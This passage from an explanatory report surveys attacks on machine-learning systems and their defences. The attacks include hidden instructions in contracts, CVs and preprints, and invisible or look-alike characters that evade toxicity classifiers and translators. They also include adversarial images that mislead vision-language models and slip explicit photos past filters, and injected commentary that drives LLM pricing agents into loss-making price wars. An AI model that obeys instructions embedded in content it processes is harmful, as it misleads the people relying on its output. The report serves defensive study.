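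These users typed the instructions themselves, so they deceived nobody. The danger would come from a document written by someone else. A seller could add a line to a contract telling the translation system to soften a penalty clause, and a buyer who relied on the translation would not see the original wording. The LessWrong tests show that the service sometimes followed instructions in the text it was supposed to translate, but they produced only short answers in brackets, which is far from a convincingly falsified contract.

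### An arrest over "good morning"

The best-known case of harm from a mistranslation involved no attacker. In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker who had posted on Facebook a photograph of himself next to a bulldozer. His Arabic caption meant "good morning", but Facebook's automatic translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew. According to the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. The police released him several hours later, after realising the mistake.

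Wallace and colleagues cite the arrest as a reason to take translation errors seriously. The model's error had a physical consequence because the photograph made the mistranslation plausible and the police acted on it without checking the short original caption, which would have prevented the arrest.

Repeating such an error on purpose would be difficult, because an attacker would have to get the victim to post a particular altered text or poison the translation of a phrase the victim was likely to use. "Good morning" would be hard to poison because a translator learns it from many correct examples. The name of a little-known person or organisation would be much easier. Xu and colleagues attached the word "fraud" to people's names and a fake web address to the names of organisations, and both attacks generally worked with 32 false pairs in their smaller training set.

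### Moderation and sentiment

Invisible changes to text can get abusive posts past a platform's filter while leaving them readable to other users. In one example from Boucher and colleagues, a classifier from IBM rated an insult 96.8% likely to be toxic. Hidden changes lowered the rating to 8.2%, although the sentence looked the same. Across 250 toxic sentences, the best attacks reduced the share that the classifier recognised by up to 75%. Invisible characters alone had no effect, probably because the classifier's tokeniser ignores them. Google's Perspective, a filter that websites use to find toxic comments, was also vulnerable in a test with 50 sentences.

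In the worst case Boucher and colleagues describe, a government incites violence in a language the platform's staff can't read. Moderators then depend on automatic translation as well as the toxicity filter, and the same hidden characters can disrupt both. Other users can still report the post, but the moderator reviewing it would see a bad translation.

Similar changes work on systems that look for false claims. *MMU NLP at CheckThat! 2024* (Roadhouse, Shardlow and Williams, 2024) used look-alike letters to change the verdicts of misinformation classifiers, testing three models on five tasks. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) attacked systems that compare a claim with written evidence. Its search program often altered the names and main verbs in the evidence, which affected the verdict and could also stop the system from finding the evidence.

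Sentiment analysis is about as easy to fool, but attackers have less to gain. With five changes per text, Boucher and colleagues got a model that sorts text into six emotions to return the emotion they chose in up to 79% of attempts. About 17% would have succeeded with no changes, because one of the six target emotions was always the model's original answer. The attack is useful only to someone who wants people and programs to read the same text differently. A customer with a complaint has no reason to want this, and a seller who fakes reviews can just write favourable ones. Companies usually average many reviews, so one misread text changes little. The clearest motive is in finance, where a company might want its filings to look harmless to software that reads them.

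### Hidden text in CVs and research papers

Applicants have long added keywords to their CVs in white text on a white background, so that a screening program would count them but a recruiter wouldn't see them. Some have now begun to hide instructions telling a language model to recommend them. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, roughly 10% of those it scanned with AI. The hiring platform Greenhouse put the share at about 1%. The two companies may count different things, and both figures cover only detected attempts, so they don't show how many applicants gained an interview this way.

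Academic papers have contained similar instructions. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints, by authors from 14 institutions in eight countries, with text hidden in white or tiny type that asked AI systems for a favourable review. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who let a chatbot do their work, while another called it inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn. The organisers of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, declared such instructions scientific misconduct.

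A hidden instruction probably affects the outcome less for a paper than for a job application, because a journal editor normally has several reviews to compare. An automated screening program may reject or advance an applicant before anyone reads the CV, so a hidden instruction can harm another applicant who never learns of it. Applicants who reach an interview still have to answer questions, so the instruction helps a nearly qualified applicant more than an unqualified one.

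### Pictures that a model misdescribes

Many systems that once analysed only text now also accept pictures, and describe or judge them in words. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered photographs so that people saw one thing and the model described another. They had no access to the commercial models and used transfer from CLIP, a family of public models that turn pictures and captions into comparable lists of numbers. Their program searched for

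$$\max_{x}\; \sum_{f \in E} \cos\big(f(x),\, f(t)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

$x_0$ is the original photograph, $x$ is the altered one, and $t$ is the picture or phrase that the model should interpret $x$ as. $E$ is the set of public models, and $f$ is the list of numbers one of them produces. The cosine is largest when two lists point in the same direction. The program solved this problem with projected gradient descent and normally let each colour value change by at most 8 of its 255 steps.

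In one experiment, researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events so that AI models would associate them with the phrase "fake news". They then asked six models, five times per photograph, whether the event was real. Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake in 37.5% of its answers, the lowest share, GPT-5.4 in 67.5%, and a Gemini model in 100%. The paper's claim that every model except Claude was fooled in most cases is slightly off, because Qwen 3.6 Plus was fooled 47.5% of the time. The companies have since released newer models.

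Wrong advice could cause physical harm. The researchers altered a picture of an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects so that models would misidentify it as a vitamin supplement for pregnant women. Six of the seven systems they tried labeled it safe to take during pregnancy. For this attack, the researchers had to raise the limit on changes to the picture fourfold, because models can read the name on the box. In another example, Grok misidentified a death cap, one of the most poisonous mushrooms, as an edible oyster mushroom and labeled it safe to eat.

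Zhang and colleagues also altered photographs of ten celebrities so that models would mistake each one for each of the others. The four models that would name people failed to give the right name in 84–96% of the 90 cases, but gave the chosen wrong name in only 22–54%.

The content moderation test used ten explicit photographs that two commercial filters had flagged with high confidence. After the program moved them towards pictures of dolls or teddy bears, both filters passed all 100 altered versions. Three image generators that had refused to turn the originals into cartoons accepted 70–100% of the altered versions, and the cartoons kept the explicit content.

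The attacker controls what the model perceives but not how it responds. Zhang and colleagues point out that no picture can make a model with access to current news announce a celebrity's death if it has found no report of one. They achieved a similar effect by altering a picture of a headline about an unnamed billionaire's death so that Grok perceived a photograph of Elon Musk, then asking Grok who it was. Grok accurately reported what it perceived and answered "Elon Musk", so anyone who read the headline would wrongly conclude that Musk had died. Searching the web may not help, because an altered photograph of Donald Trump also made Google's image search return results about Musk.

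### What the defences cost

An operator can remove invisible characters before a text reaches the model. This does little harm in English, but it damages legitimate text elsewhere, because Persian spelling uses one of these characters inside ordinary words, several Indian scripts need them to select the right form of a letter, and some emoji are made of simpler ones joined by an invisible character. Removing them only between Latin letters is safer, but attackers can still use them in other scripts.

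Characters that control the order of text have a legitimate use when Arabic or Hebrew appears beside English. Boucher and colleagues suggest that some applications can remove them or show a warning. As a more general solution, they propose reordering the text before the model processes it, so that the model receives the letters in the order shown on screen. They see little legitimate use for backspaces in a model's input, so a program can apply the deletions or show a warning.

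Look-alike letters are harder to handle. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, includes a procedure that merges variants of the same letter, but it keeps Latin and Cyrillic letters separate because they belong to different alphabets. Its most thorough form also turns "10²" into "102". A program could convert every Cyrillic look-alike to Latin, but that would corrupt genuine Russian text. It could instead flag words that mix the two alphabets, but this would miss words made entirely of look-alikes and wrongly flag English brand names with Russian endings.

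A more general solution is to turn the text into a picture and have a character-recognition program read it, so that the model receives only what a person would see. In tests by Boucher and colleagues, this stopped every attack that used invisible, reordered or deleted characters and most of those that used look-alikes. It also lowered the translator's BLEU score on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the program sometimes misread the text. That figure is for English in a font the program had trained on, and the drop would probably be larger for scripts that such programs read less accurately.

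Attackers can target the recognition program itself. *Invisible Threats* (2023) examined a backdoor that makes the program add invisible characters to its output when a picture contains a certain pattern. An operator who creates the picture from stored text controls its pixels and can keep the pattern out. If the document arrives as a scan or photograph, the sender controls the pixels and can include the pattern or use the attacks by Zhang and colleagues.

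Reading the rendered page also exposes hidden text in CVs. White letters on a white page are invisible when rendered but remain in the file, so the operator can compare the two versions and flag large differences. Some differences are innocent, because scanned documents often contain an invisible layer of text that makes them searchable, and an applicant shouldn't lose a job because of it.

None of these filters stops an instruction written in visible, ordinary text. A translation service can use a model trained only to translate, as Google's Classic mode apparently does, but would lose whatever accuracy the newer model adds. The service could also translate the output back and compare it with the original, which would reveal that an answer had replaced a question. That roughly doubles the computation and might still miss a small change in one clause.

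Human review works only if the reviewer can see the error. Someone reading a post on screen won't notice invisible characters, and someone who knows only the target language can't tell that a fluent translation is wrong. Platforms and police forces would need readers of every language they deal with, which is expensive for rare languages. They could limit the checks to decisions with serious consequences. A second translation service costs almost nothing and may catch an accidental error. Agreement between two services is weaker evidence when somebody may have altered the text, because Boucher and colleagues found that inputs made to mislead Google's translator also misled Microsoft's.

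## How can buyers, suppliers and rivals manipulate automated prices?

A pricing program mainly has to estimate how many people will buy at each price. Suppose 40% of visitors buy a product at $50 and 30% buy it at $60. The lower price brings in $20 per visitor and the higher one $18, so the program keeps the lower price. It learns those percentages by trying prices and recording who buys. Personalised pricing also uses data about each customer, such as location, device or income, to estimate what that customer would pay. Many programs also track competitors' prices and how much stock or how many workers are available.

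Each of these inputs comes from somebody with an interest in the result. Buyers provide the customer data and decide whether to buy, suppliers decide how much to offer, and rivals set the competing prices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning improves decisions from sampled outcomes and needs no explicit model of the environment. A pricing program that learns this way has no independent description of the market, so it can't easily recognise a faked outcome.

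### What a buyer gains by misreporting

*Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) models a buyer who alters their own data to get a lower price. Altering the data takes effort or money and doesn't change what the product is worth to the buyer. The paper cites a 2014 study that found Home Depot's website charging Android users more. A shopper could avoid this with a browser extension that reports a different device, but would first have to discover the price difference and learn to use the extension. A loan applicant who inflates their income or the value of their house may have to prepare false documents or pay an appraiser for a generous valuation.

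In the simplest case the price depends on one reported feature. Let $k$ be the amount by which the price rises for each unit of that feature, and let the buyer understate it by $d$. The model assumes a cost of $\tfrac12 A d^2$, so small lies are cheap and large ones quickly become expensive. The buyer's net gain is

$$k\,d-\tfrac12 A\,d^2,$$

which is largest at $d=k/A$. If the price rises by $10 per unit and $A$ is 20, the cost is $10 times $d^2$ and the best lie is half a unit. The price falls by $5, the lie costs $2.50, and the buyer is $2.50 better off. A seller who would have made the sale anyway loses the full $5, half of which goes to waste on the effort of lying.

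The buyer's best lie lowers the price by $k^2/A$. If the price rose by $20 per unit instead of $10, the buyer would understate by a whole unit and the price would drop by $20, four times as much as before. So buyers have most reason to falsify the features that affect the price most. Checking documents makes lying more expensive. If it doubled the cost to $20 times $d^2$, the price cut at $10 per unit would shrink from $5 to $2.50.

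The quadratic cost suits a feature that a buyer can adjust gradually, such as income or annual mileage. It fits the Home Depot example poorly because a device either is or isn't an Android phone. In that case, the shopper compares the full price difference with the effort of installing an extension.

Buyers misreport information when they know that their answers set the price. In 2017 the data company Verisk estimated that missing or wrong information about drivers, mileage and similar details cost American car insurers $29 billion a year in premiums. Verisk sells services that check such information, so it had a reason to estimate high, and some of the errors are presumably honest. Online shoppers use milder methods, such as clearing cookies, comparing prices while logged out, opening new accounts to get introductory discounts, or leaving goods in a basket in the hope that the shop will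 send a coupon.

### Why a seller who ignores this keeps underpricing

Researchers measure a pricing policy by its regret, the revenue it loses compared with a seller who knows how buyers value the product and sees their true features. Over $T$ buyers,

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\,p_t^{*}\,\mathbf{1}(v_t\ge p_t^{*})-p_t\,\mathbf{1}(v_t\ge p_t)\Big].$$

Here $v_t$ is the most buyer $t$ would pay, $p_t$ is the price the policy sets, and $p_t^{*}$ is the best price for that buyer's true features. Each bracketed condition equals 1 if the buyer accepts the price and 0 otherwise. Even the better-informed seller doesn't know $v_t$ exactly, because buyers with the same features differ in ways the data don't capture.

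If a policy learns well, its average regret per buyer shrinks towards zero, but this doesn't happen when the seller ignores manipulation. Suppose the seller knows exactly how the true feature affects what people will pay, but each buyer understates that feature by half a unit. Every price the seller calculates is then $5 too low. More sales data wouldn't correct this error, because it would only make the formula more precise.

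The average loss is smaller than $5, because a lower price also attracts some extra buyers. Suppose the most that a person with a certain true feature would pay is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $200. The best price is $100, which half of them accept, so the seller earns $50 per visitor. At $95, 52.5% accept and the seller earns $49.875. The loss is only 12.5 cents per visitor, but it never shrinks, so it comes to $125,000 after a million visitors. At $80 the seller earns $48 per visitor, so a price cut four times as large costs 16 times as much.

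Liu and colleagues prove, for one set of market conditions, that a seller who ignores manipulation has regret that grows in proportion to the number of buyers. They conclude that such a seller does no better than one who sets prices at random, but this holds only for the rate at which regret grows. In the example above, random prices between $0 and $200 would bring in an average of $33.33 per visitor, a loss of $16.67, while manipulation loses the seller 12.5 cents.

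The proof also concerns a seller who learns a formula from honest data and then applies it to manipulated data. A seller who kept refitting the formula to the reported features could do better. If everyone understated by half a unit, people who reported 3 would buy like people whose true value is 3.5, and the refitted formula would raise prices accordingly. This correction fails when only some buyers lie, because the formula then fits the average buyer, undercharging liars and overcharging honest customers.

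### Pricing that expects manipulation

The policy that Liu and colleagues propose alternates between two phases. In the first, the seller charges each buyer a random price between zero and a set maximum. The price doesn't depend on the buyer's data, so there is nothing to gain from lying, and the seller can learn from true features how much people are willing to pay. In the second phase, the seller uses what it has learned to set prices, but first adds back the amount by which a rational buyer would have understated. In the one-feature example, the program treats a report of 3 as 3.5. With several features, the correction is

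$$p=g\big(\hat\theta^{\top}x+\hat\beta^{\top}A^{-1}\hat\beta\; g'(\hat\theta^{\top}x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the reported data (with a 1 added for the constant term), $\hat\theta$ is the estimated effect of each item in $x$ on the buyer's valuation, and $\hat\beta$ is the part of $\hat\theta$ that belongs to the features. The function $g$ turns an estimated valuation into the best price, and $g'$ is its slope. $A$ is now a table of numbers, because falsifying one feature can make it easier or harder to falsify another.

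Random prices lose money, so the seller offers them to a shrinking share of buyers. Each round is twice as long as the one before, but its random phase grows only with the square root of the round's length. With the settings in the paper's experiments, 141 of the 200 buyers in the first round get random prices, compared with 1,131 of the 12,800 in the seventh. Total regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$, so a hundred times as many buyers means about ten times the regret, and the average loss per buyer falls by about 90%. Liu and colleagues prove that no policy can achieve a better rate in this setting.

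If the seller doesn't know how much it costs buyers to lie, it can learn this by comparing what each returning customer reported in the two phases. In simulations, it was enough for 0.05% to 0.1% of buyers to return.

The correction protects the seller but doesn't stop buyers from lying. A buyer who understates their feature by half a unit now gets the price that matches their true feature, while a truthful buyer pays $5 more. The lie costs $2.50, so every buyer does best to lie just to avoid the surcharge. Customers who are honest or don't know how to manipulate the price pay the most. The main version of the model avoids this problem by assuming that all buyers find lying equally costly and choose the best lie, though a supplement lets the costs vary.

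The policy also relies on buyers telling the truth when prices are random. Telling the truth makes sense for a single purchase, provided buyers believe the seller's announcement that the price is random. But the version that uses returning customers stores their honest answers and uses them to set later prices, so a buyer who expects to come back has a reason to lie in both phases.

Liu and colleagues tested the policy on 208,805 American car-loan applications from 2002 to 2004. They fitted a model of who accepted which loan, treated it as the truth and simulated 20 samples of 12,800 applicants. Regret rose much faster for the policy that ignored manipulation. The loan data was real, but the researchers assumed how much each applicant would falsify. The four features were the approved loan amount, the applicant's credit score, banks' prime lending rate and a competitor's rate. An applicant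 can't misreport the prime rate, and a lender normally gets the credit score from a credit bureau.

### Separating what buyers report from what sellers can check

*SALE* (Zou, Li and Zheng, 2026) builds that distinction into the policy by dividing the features into verified ones, which the seller checks against its own records or outside data, and reported ones, which the buyer can falsify at a cost. A car insurer, for example, may have an applicant's claims history on file but rely on the applicant for the car's mileage. The policy corrects only the reported features.

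Verified features also make the random prices less wasteful. The program calculates the lowest and highest amounts that a person with those verified features might pay, whatever other features they report, and adds a margin for error. It then draws the random price from that range. Since the range doesn't depend on anything buyers report, they still have no reason to lie.

Suppose possible prices run from $0 to $140, and the verified features show that a certain buyer would pay between $60 and $100. The true figure is $90. A random price between $60 and $100 is acceptable to this buyer 75% of the time. The program records a sale as $100 and a refusal as $60, which averages out to the right answer:

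$$0.75\times 100+0.25\times 60=90.$$

If the program chose random prices across the full range and recorded a sale as $140 and a refusal as $0, the recorded results would also average $90. But their variance would be 4,500 instead of 300, so the program would need about 15 times as many buyers for an equally precise estimate. It would also often offer the product at $20 to someone willing to pay $90.

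In simulations of 819,000 buyers, the policy had 33–48% less regret than an otherwise identical one that drew its random prices from the full range. The advantage held with 20, 100 and 1,000 features. The simulations favoured the policy because four-fifths of the features were verified, including four of the five that affected what buyers would pay. A seller that relies mostly on what customers report would gain less.

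Zou and colleagues also drop the assumption that the seller knows how valuations vary among people with the same features. This makes the policy more realistic, but it learns more slowly. Ignoring slower-growing factors, its worst-case regret grows no faster than $T^{0.69}$, compared with $T^{0.5}$ for the policy of Liu and colleagues. Narrower price ranges reduce the regret by a constant factor without changing that rate. As in the earlier model, each buyer knows the general pricing formula and considers only the current purchase.

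### False refusals and false purchases

A buyer can also mislead the program by choosing whether to buy. *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing*, by Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), studies a seller whose sales records contain up to $C$ false entries. In its model, all buyers value the product equally, and the seller learns only whether each one accepted the price.

A natural way for a program to find the best price is to keep halving the range of possible prices, but one fake refusal can ruin the search. Suppose the product is worth $80 to everyone and the search starts between $0 and $100. The program tries $50, and a bot visits the page and leaves without buying. The program then rules out prices of $50 and above. Every later customer accepts the price offered, so it settles just under $50, and the seller earns about $30 less on each sale than it could have.

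Kalupahana and colleagues prevent this by checking both ends of the current range before each halving. If the product's value lies between $0 and $50, customers should refuse to pay $50. If a customer pays it, the program returns to the previous, wider range. Each step with honest answers brings the search one step closer to the right price, and each step with a false answer sets it back by at most one step, so the search can recover from a few false answers.

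Once the range is tiny, the program has to check whether it is correct. If at most $C$ answers are false and $C$ is known, the program can check both ends $C+1$ times, since nobody could fake that many results. If $C$ is unknown, it keeps testing the upper end at random but less and less often, because each test of a price that is slightly too high loses a sale.

Regret is then at most proportional to $C+\log T$ when the seller knows $C$, and to $C+\log^2 T$ when it doesn't. The best earlier results multiplied $C$ by $\log\log T$. The new bounds resolve an open theoretical question, but the practical gain may be small, because $\log\log T$ is only about 4.3 for a million buyers and 4.9 for a billion. The hidden constants could matter as much. Adding up the bounds in the proof for known $C$ gives a loss of up to 19 times the maximum price for each false answer, though the actual loss may be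 much lower.

Kalupahana and colleagues show that no deterministic policy can remove the damage entirely, because the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to $C$. If bots make up a fixed 1% of visitors, $C$ grows with the traffic and so does the loss. A seller should expect attempts to push the price down more often than up, because refusing to buy is free, while a false purchase costs money unless the attacker can get a refund. The method does not yet cover personalised prices, where each customer may value the product differently.

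### Drivers who log off

Ride-hailing services raise fares when passengers outnumber available drivers. In 2017 researchers at the University of Warwick and New York University described posts on an online forum in which Uber drivers urged each other to log off together until fares rose. Uber replied that this was neither widespread nor allowed. Two years later, the Washington television station WJLA filmed Uber and Lyft drivers doing the same at Reagan National Airport. They turned off their apps a few minutes before a plane landed, waited for the extra charge to appear and logged back on to collect it. One driver said the extra charge was usually $10 or $12 and sometimes as much as $19.

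In a 2020 study in *Nature Communications*, Schröder and colleagues used game theory to show when drivers gain from creating such a shortage. They also found price patterns at Reagan National and elsewhere that fit the theory. Price data alone can't show why drivers were offline, so the filmed accounts are the stronger evidence for that airport.

The drivers have to coordinate because each is tempted to stay online while the others log off. Suppose 40 drivers are waiting for 30 passengers, and the program adds 50 cents to each fare for every passenger without a driver. If ten drivers log off, there are still enough cars and fares stay the same. If 20 log off, the extra charge is $5, and if all 40 do, it is $15. But a driver who stays online while the other 39 log off gets a passenger at once, with an extra charge of $14.50. An airport makes the agreement easier to keep, because the drivers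 wait in the same car park and know when the planes land.

The drivers really are unavailable while logged off, so they aren't falsifying anything. The program wrongly treats a pause of a few minutes as a lasting shortage. It could instead use the average number of drivers over the past ten minutes. If all 40 drivers logged off for two minutes, that average would fall only to 32, still enough for 30 passengers. But fares would also rise more slowly in a real shortage, when a higher price helps bring in more drivers.

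### Bots that hold seats or stock

Online shops and airlines often reserve an item for several minutes while the customer pays. A bot can reserve it, let the reservation lapse and reserve it again without paying. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, calls this "denial of inventory" and lists it among the automated threats to websites.

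Airlines typically sell a limited number of seats at each fare, so reserving seats without buying them can change the price directly. If 20 seats remain at $100 and the next ones cost $150, a bot that holds all 20 makes every real customer see $150. If each reservation lasts 20 minutes, the bot has to make 1,440 a day to keep holding the seats. A rival airline might do this because some customers would switch. A traveller might instead hold seats until shortly before departure, hoping that the airline will cut the fare to fill them once they are released. If the airline's forecasting model counts reservations as demand, the false ones can also distort later prices.

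Competitors have accused each other of similar tactics. In 2016 Uber sued its Indian rival Ola, alleging that people working for Ola had used about 94,000 fake accounts to make more than 400,000 false bookings, which Ola denied. False bookings occupy drivers and look like demand, so they could raise fares for real passengers. Uber, however, complained mainly about the drivers it had lost.

Bots that complete purchases are better documented. In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued a ticket broker, Key Investment Group, alleging that it had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to get around purchase limits and buy about 380,000 tickets in just over a year. Walmart reported in 2020 that it had blocked more than 20 million bot attempts in the first half-hour of a PlayStation 5 sale. These buyers wanted to resell goods at a profit, which didn't require a seller's pricing program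 to make a mistake. The cases show that bots can operate on the scale needed to distort demand data, but not that anyone used them for that purpose.

A seller can discourage false reservations by making them expire sooner, asking for a deposit or limiting how many each customer can have at once. Counting only paid bookings as demand protects the forecast, but real customers still can't buy the seats that the bot is holding.

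### When rivals' programs read each other's prices

A company can influence a rival's pricing program by changing its own public prices. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used programs that read each other's price for a biology book about flies. The first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and the second's set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each pair of updates therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the book reached nearly $23.7 million before somebody noticed. The price could rise this far without an attack because neither program had an upper limit.

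The FTC claims in its 2023 antitrust complaint that Amazon exploited this kind of automatic response. It alleges that a program called Project Nessie predicted which products other shops' software would reprice to follow Amazon, raised Amazon's prices for those products and earned the company more than $1 billion. Amazon says that the FTC mischaracterises the program and that the company stopped using it years ago. If the FTC is right, these were real prices that customers paid, so a rival's filter for false data would not have flagged them.

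### Changing how a rival's agent sees the market

Large language model agents that set prices may also respond to how somebody presents the data. Lee and Park (2026) tested this in *Market Signal Injection*, using a simulated market in which two or three companies each used an agent to set their price in 300 rounds. Every product cost $1 to make, and customers tended to choose cheaper products but could also buy nothing. With two companies, ordinary competition leads to a price of about $1.47, while a price of about $1.92 maximises their joint profit.

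The attacker is one of the companies and can edit the market report that a rival's agent reads, but not the agent's instructions or the model itself. The researchers tested three kinds of change:

- a different format for competitors' prices, such as cents or words instead of dollars
- a different order of the companies in the list
- an added sentence of market commentary, for example one describing weak demand.

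None of them contains instructions for the agent. The third resembles the information injection that misled trading agents, but here the agent already had the figures that determined demand, so it did not need the commentary to work out demand.

Lee and Park summarised the results with an index of the companies' average profit, $\bar\pi$:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi_{\text{competition}}}{\pi_{\text{monopoly}}-\pi_{\text{competition}}}$$

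An index of 0 means the normal profit under competition, and 1 means the profit the companies would earn if they set prices together. With two companies, those profits are about 22 and 34 cents per potential customer, so an index of about $-1.95$ means no profit, and a lower index means a loss. The table gives the average index over five runs with two companies. In the attacks, one company's report contained a sentence describing a stagnating market.

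| Model | No attack | Added sentence | Sentence with text filter | Sentence with price limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | −0.15 | −3.84 | +0.36 | −1.89 |
| Llama-8B | −1.19 | −3.95 | −0.21 | −1.70 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.08 | −3.78 | −1.45 | −1.74 |
| Qwen-7B | −1.75 | −2.47 | −1.41 | −1.85 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.59 | −1.95 | +0.61 | −1.52 |
| GPT-4o | +0.61 | −1.88 | +0.08 | −1.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.72 | −0.41 | +0.59 | −1.09 |

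The first four are small models that anyone can download, and with all of them the companies ended up selling at a loss. Gemma-9B's index of −3.84 corresponds to a price of roughly 57 cents if both companies charged the same. The simulation didn't allow prices below 50 cents (an index of about −4.1), which may have stopped them from falling further.

Lee and Park found that larger models weren't consistently more robust, as measured by how far the index fell. The pattern is clearer in the index's final level. With the five larger open models (14 to 72 billion parameters), it ended between −1.83 and −1.94, so the companies were selling close to cost but not below it. With some of these models, the companies had little profit to lose. With Gemma-27B, for example, the index was already −1.85 without an attack and fell by only 0.04 under one. A small fall can therefore reflect poor pricing before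 the attack rather than resistance to manipulation.

The effect came from the sentence's content. In a separate test, the researchers put neutral sentences in the same place. With three small models, none of the nine comparisons with an unmodified report showed a statistically significant change, while the gloomy sentence had a significant effect on all three models.

The results for format and order are less certain. Llama-8B's index rose by an average of 1.28 across the format changes, which would mean higher profits. But its index without any attack was −1.19 in the main experiment and +0.79 in the control experiment, though the market was the same. That unexplained difference of nearly 2 is larger than the effect of the format changes but smaller than the effect of the gloomy sentence, which lowered the index in both experiments.

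### The attacker's prices fall too

The companies that received unaltered reports also cut their prices, because their agents responded to the victim's lower price. With two companies, the other company's price fell 83–99% as much as the victim's, and with three companies the range was 65–99%. Lee and Park calculate that a profit-maximising company would match about 42% of a small price cut by its only competitor. The cuts in the experiment were large, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the agents followed each other's price cuts further than was good for their companies' profits.

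The attacker is one of the companies that follow. If it also uses an agent to set its prices, it shares the losses, and the customers gain. The gloomy sentence therefore looks like sabotage, useful mainly to a company that can outlast its rival in a price war or that takes its own agent offline first. Lee and Park didn't test whether any company left the market or whether prices later rose.

The experiment assumes that a company can tamper with its rival's input. Lee and Park suggest that it might do so through an intermediary that formats price data or supplies market commentary. They state that their simulations don't show that competitors do this in real markets.

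### A text filter and a set of price limits

The first defence that Lee and Park tested cleans the market report before the agent reads it, by deleting the commentary line and converting some price formats back to the usual one. With most of the models, this returned profits to around their normal level or higher. The test was easy, though, because the added sentence always followed the same label and the filter deleted every line with that label. An attacker would get past the filter by putting the sentence somewhere else. The filter also deletes true commentary, which can be useful in a real market where nobody knows the demand in advance.

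The second defence limits the price to between $1 and $2.50, and each change to 15% of the previous price. The agent's instructions state these limits, and a program checks its answer against them. The limits prevented sales below cost, but with most models the companies made very little profit. The 15% limit only delays the fall in price, since a price of $1.47 can drop to $1.25, then $1.06, then the $1 minimum in just three of the 300 rounds. With Claude Haiku 4.5, profits were lower with the limits than without them.

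A minimum price somewhat above cost might protect more of the profit, but the researchers didn't test one. It would also stop the company from matching a competitor's real price cut. Even a low minimum is worthwhile, because automatic pricing can fail even without an attacker. In December 2014, a fault in the pricing program RepricerExpress cut the prices of many British sellers on Amazon to one penny for about an hour.

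Lee and Park also trained simple detectors on the internal activity of four of the small models. The best kind separated attacked reports from normal ones perfectly in all 11 cases. But the detectors were trained and tested on the same attacks, and they can't distinguish malicious comments from honest ones. An operator also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide.

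### How common is personalised pricing?

Buyers can profit from false data only if a seller uses that data to set prices. Insurers and lenders do so openly. For ordinary shops the evidence is much less clear, partly because a customer who notices a different price can't tell whether the price changed with demand, the shop is testing random prices, or the shop is charging them more because of their data.

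The FTC asked eight companies about their pricing services in 2024, and its staff published early findings from six of them in January 2025. Those companies had at least 250 clients, including grocery and clothing shops. Their tools could use a person's location, browsing history, mouse movements and the products they had left in a basket. The findings show what sellers could do with these tools, but not how many clients charged individual customers different prices. The staff used hypothetical examples to protect the companies' confidential information.

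In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative published a test in which 437 volunteers checked grocery prices on the delivery service Instacart at the same time. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart said it assigned the prices at random and didn't use personal data, and it ended its price tests later that month. If the prices were random, this was the kind of pricing that Liu and colleagues need for their honest phase. The public reaction suggests that a well-known shop may not be able to use random pricing for long.

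Delta faced similar suspicions after it said in July 2025 that AI helped set 3% of its domestic fares and that it aimed for 20% by the end of the year. When three senators asked whether it would charge customers individual prices, the airline replied that it didn't use personal data to set fares and had no plans to. In Britain, many fans believed that an algorithm had raised the price of Oasis tickets during the 2024 sale. The Competition and Markets Authority found no evidence of this. Ticketmaster had sold cheaper standing tickets first and then released others at a higher price.

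The most systematic measurement is a 2018 study for the European Commission, which compared 160 websites in eight countries. It found different prices for identical products in 6% of cases, with a median difference of less than 1.6%, and no consistent evidence of personalised pricing. Sellers' tools have improved a great deal since then, so these figures may be far too low for 2026.

Regulators have responded mainly by requiring disclosure. Since May 2022 sellers in the European Union have had to tell consumers when an automated system has personalised a price. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires a notice next to any price that an algorithm set using the customer's personal data. In January 2026 California's attorney general began asking retailers, grocers and hotel companies how they use such data in pricing. None of these efforts has yet shown what share of prices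 depends on who the customer is. The notices could eventually show this, and they will also help buyers see where changing their data might get them a lower price.

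## Which of these attacks would a real attacker use?

People have deliberately manipulated all four kinds of system. Fraudsters have worn masks to fool face recognition, traders have placed false orders, job applicants have hidden instructions in CVs, and drivers have logged off together to raise fares. None of these cases appears to have involved an optimised input, which a program finds by following a model's gradient or testing many changes. Researchers disagree about whether optimised attacks are impractical or merely hard to detect.

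### The attacker that researchers assume

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined papers that propose defences against small changes to a model's input. Well over fifty of them assumed much the same attacker, who receives a randomly chosen input, may change it only within a small limit, and succeeds if the model makes a mistake. A real attacker can usually choose a different input or make a change that anyone can see. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make a change no person could detect, and found no compelling example.

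Researchers have designed patterns to make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, but knocking the sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Similarly, someone who wants to pass a guarded entrance as an authorised person would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to patterned glasses, which fool only the software.

The main limit on a real attacker is usually the content they have to preserve. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but viewers will put up with odd cropping. Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a compelling example of a real attack in which the change to the input has to go unnoticed. Hidden text in a CV comes closest, because it may backfire if the recruiter notices it. But it adds whole sentences to the model's input, so a defence against small changes wouldn't stop it.

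### How known attackers work

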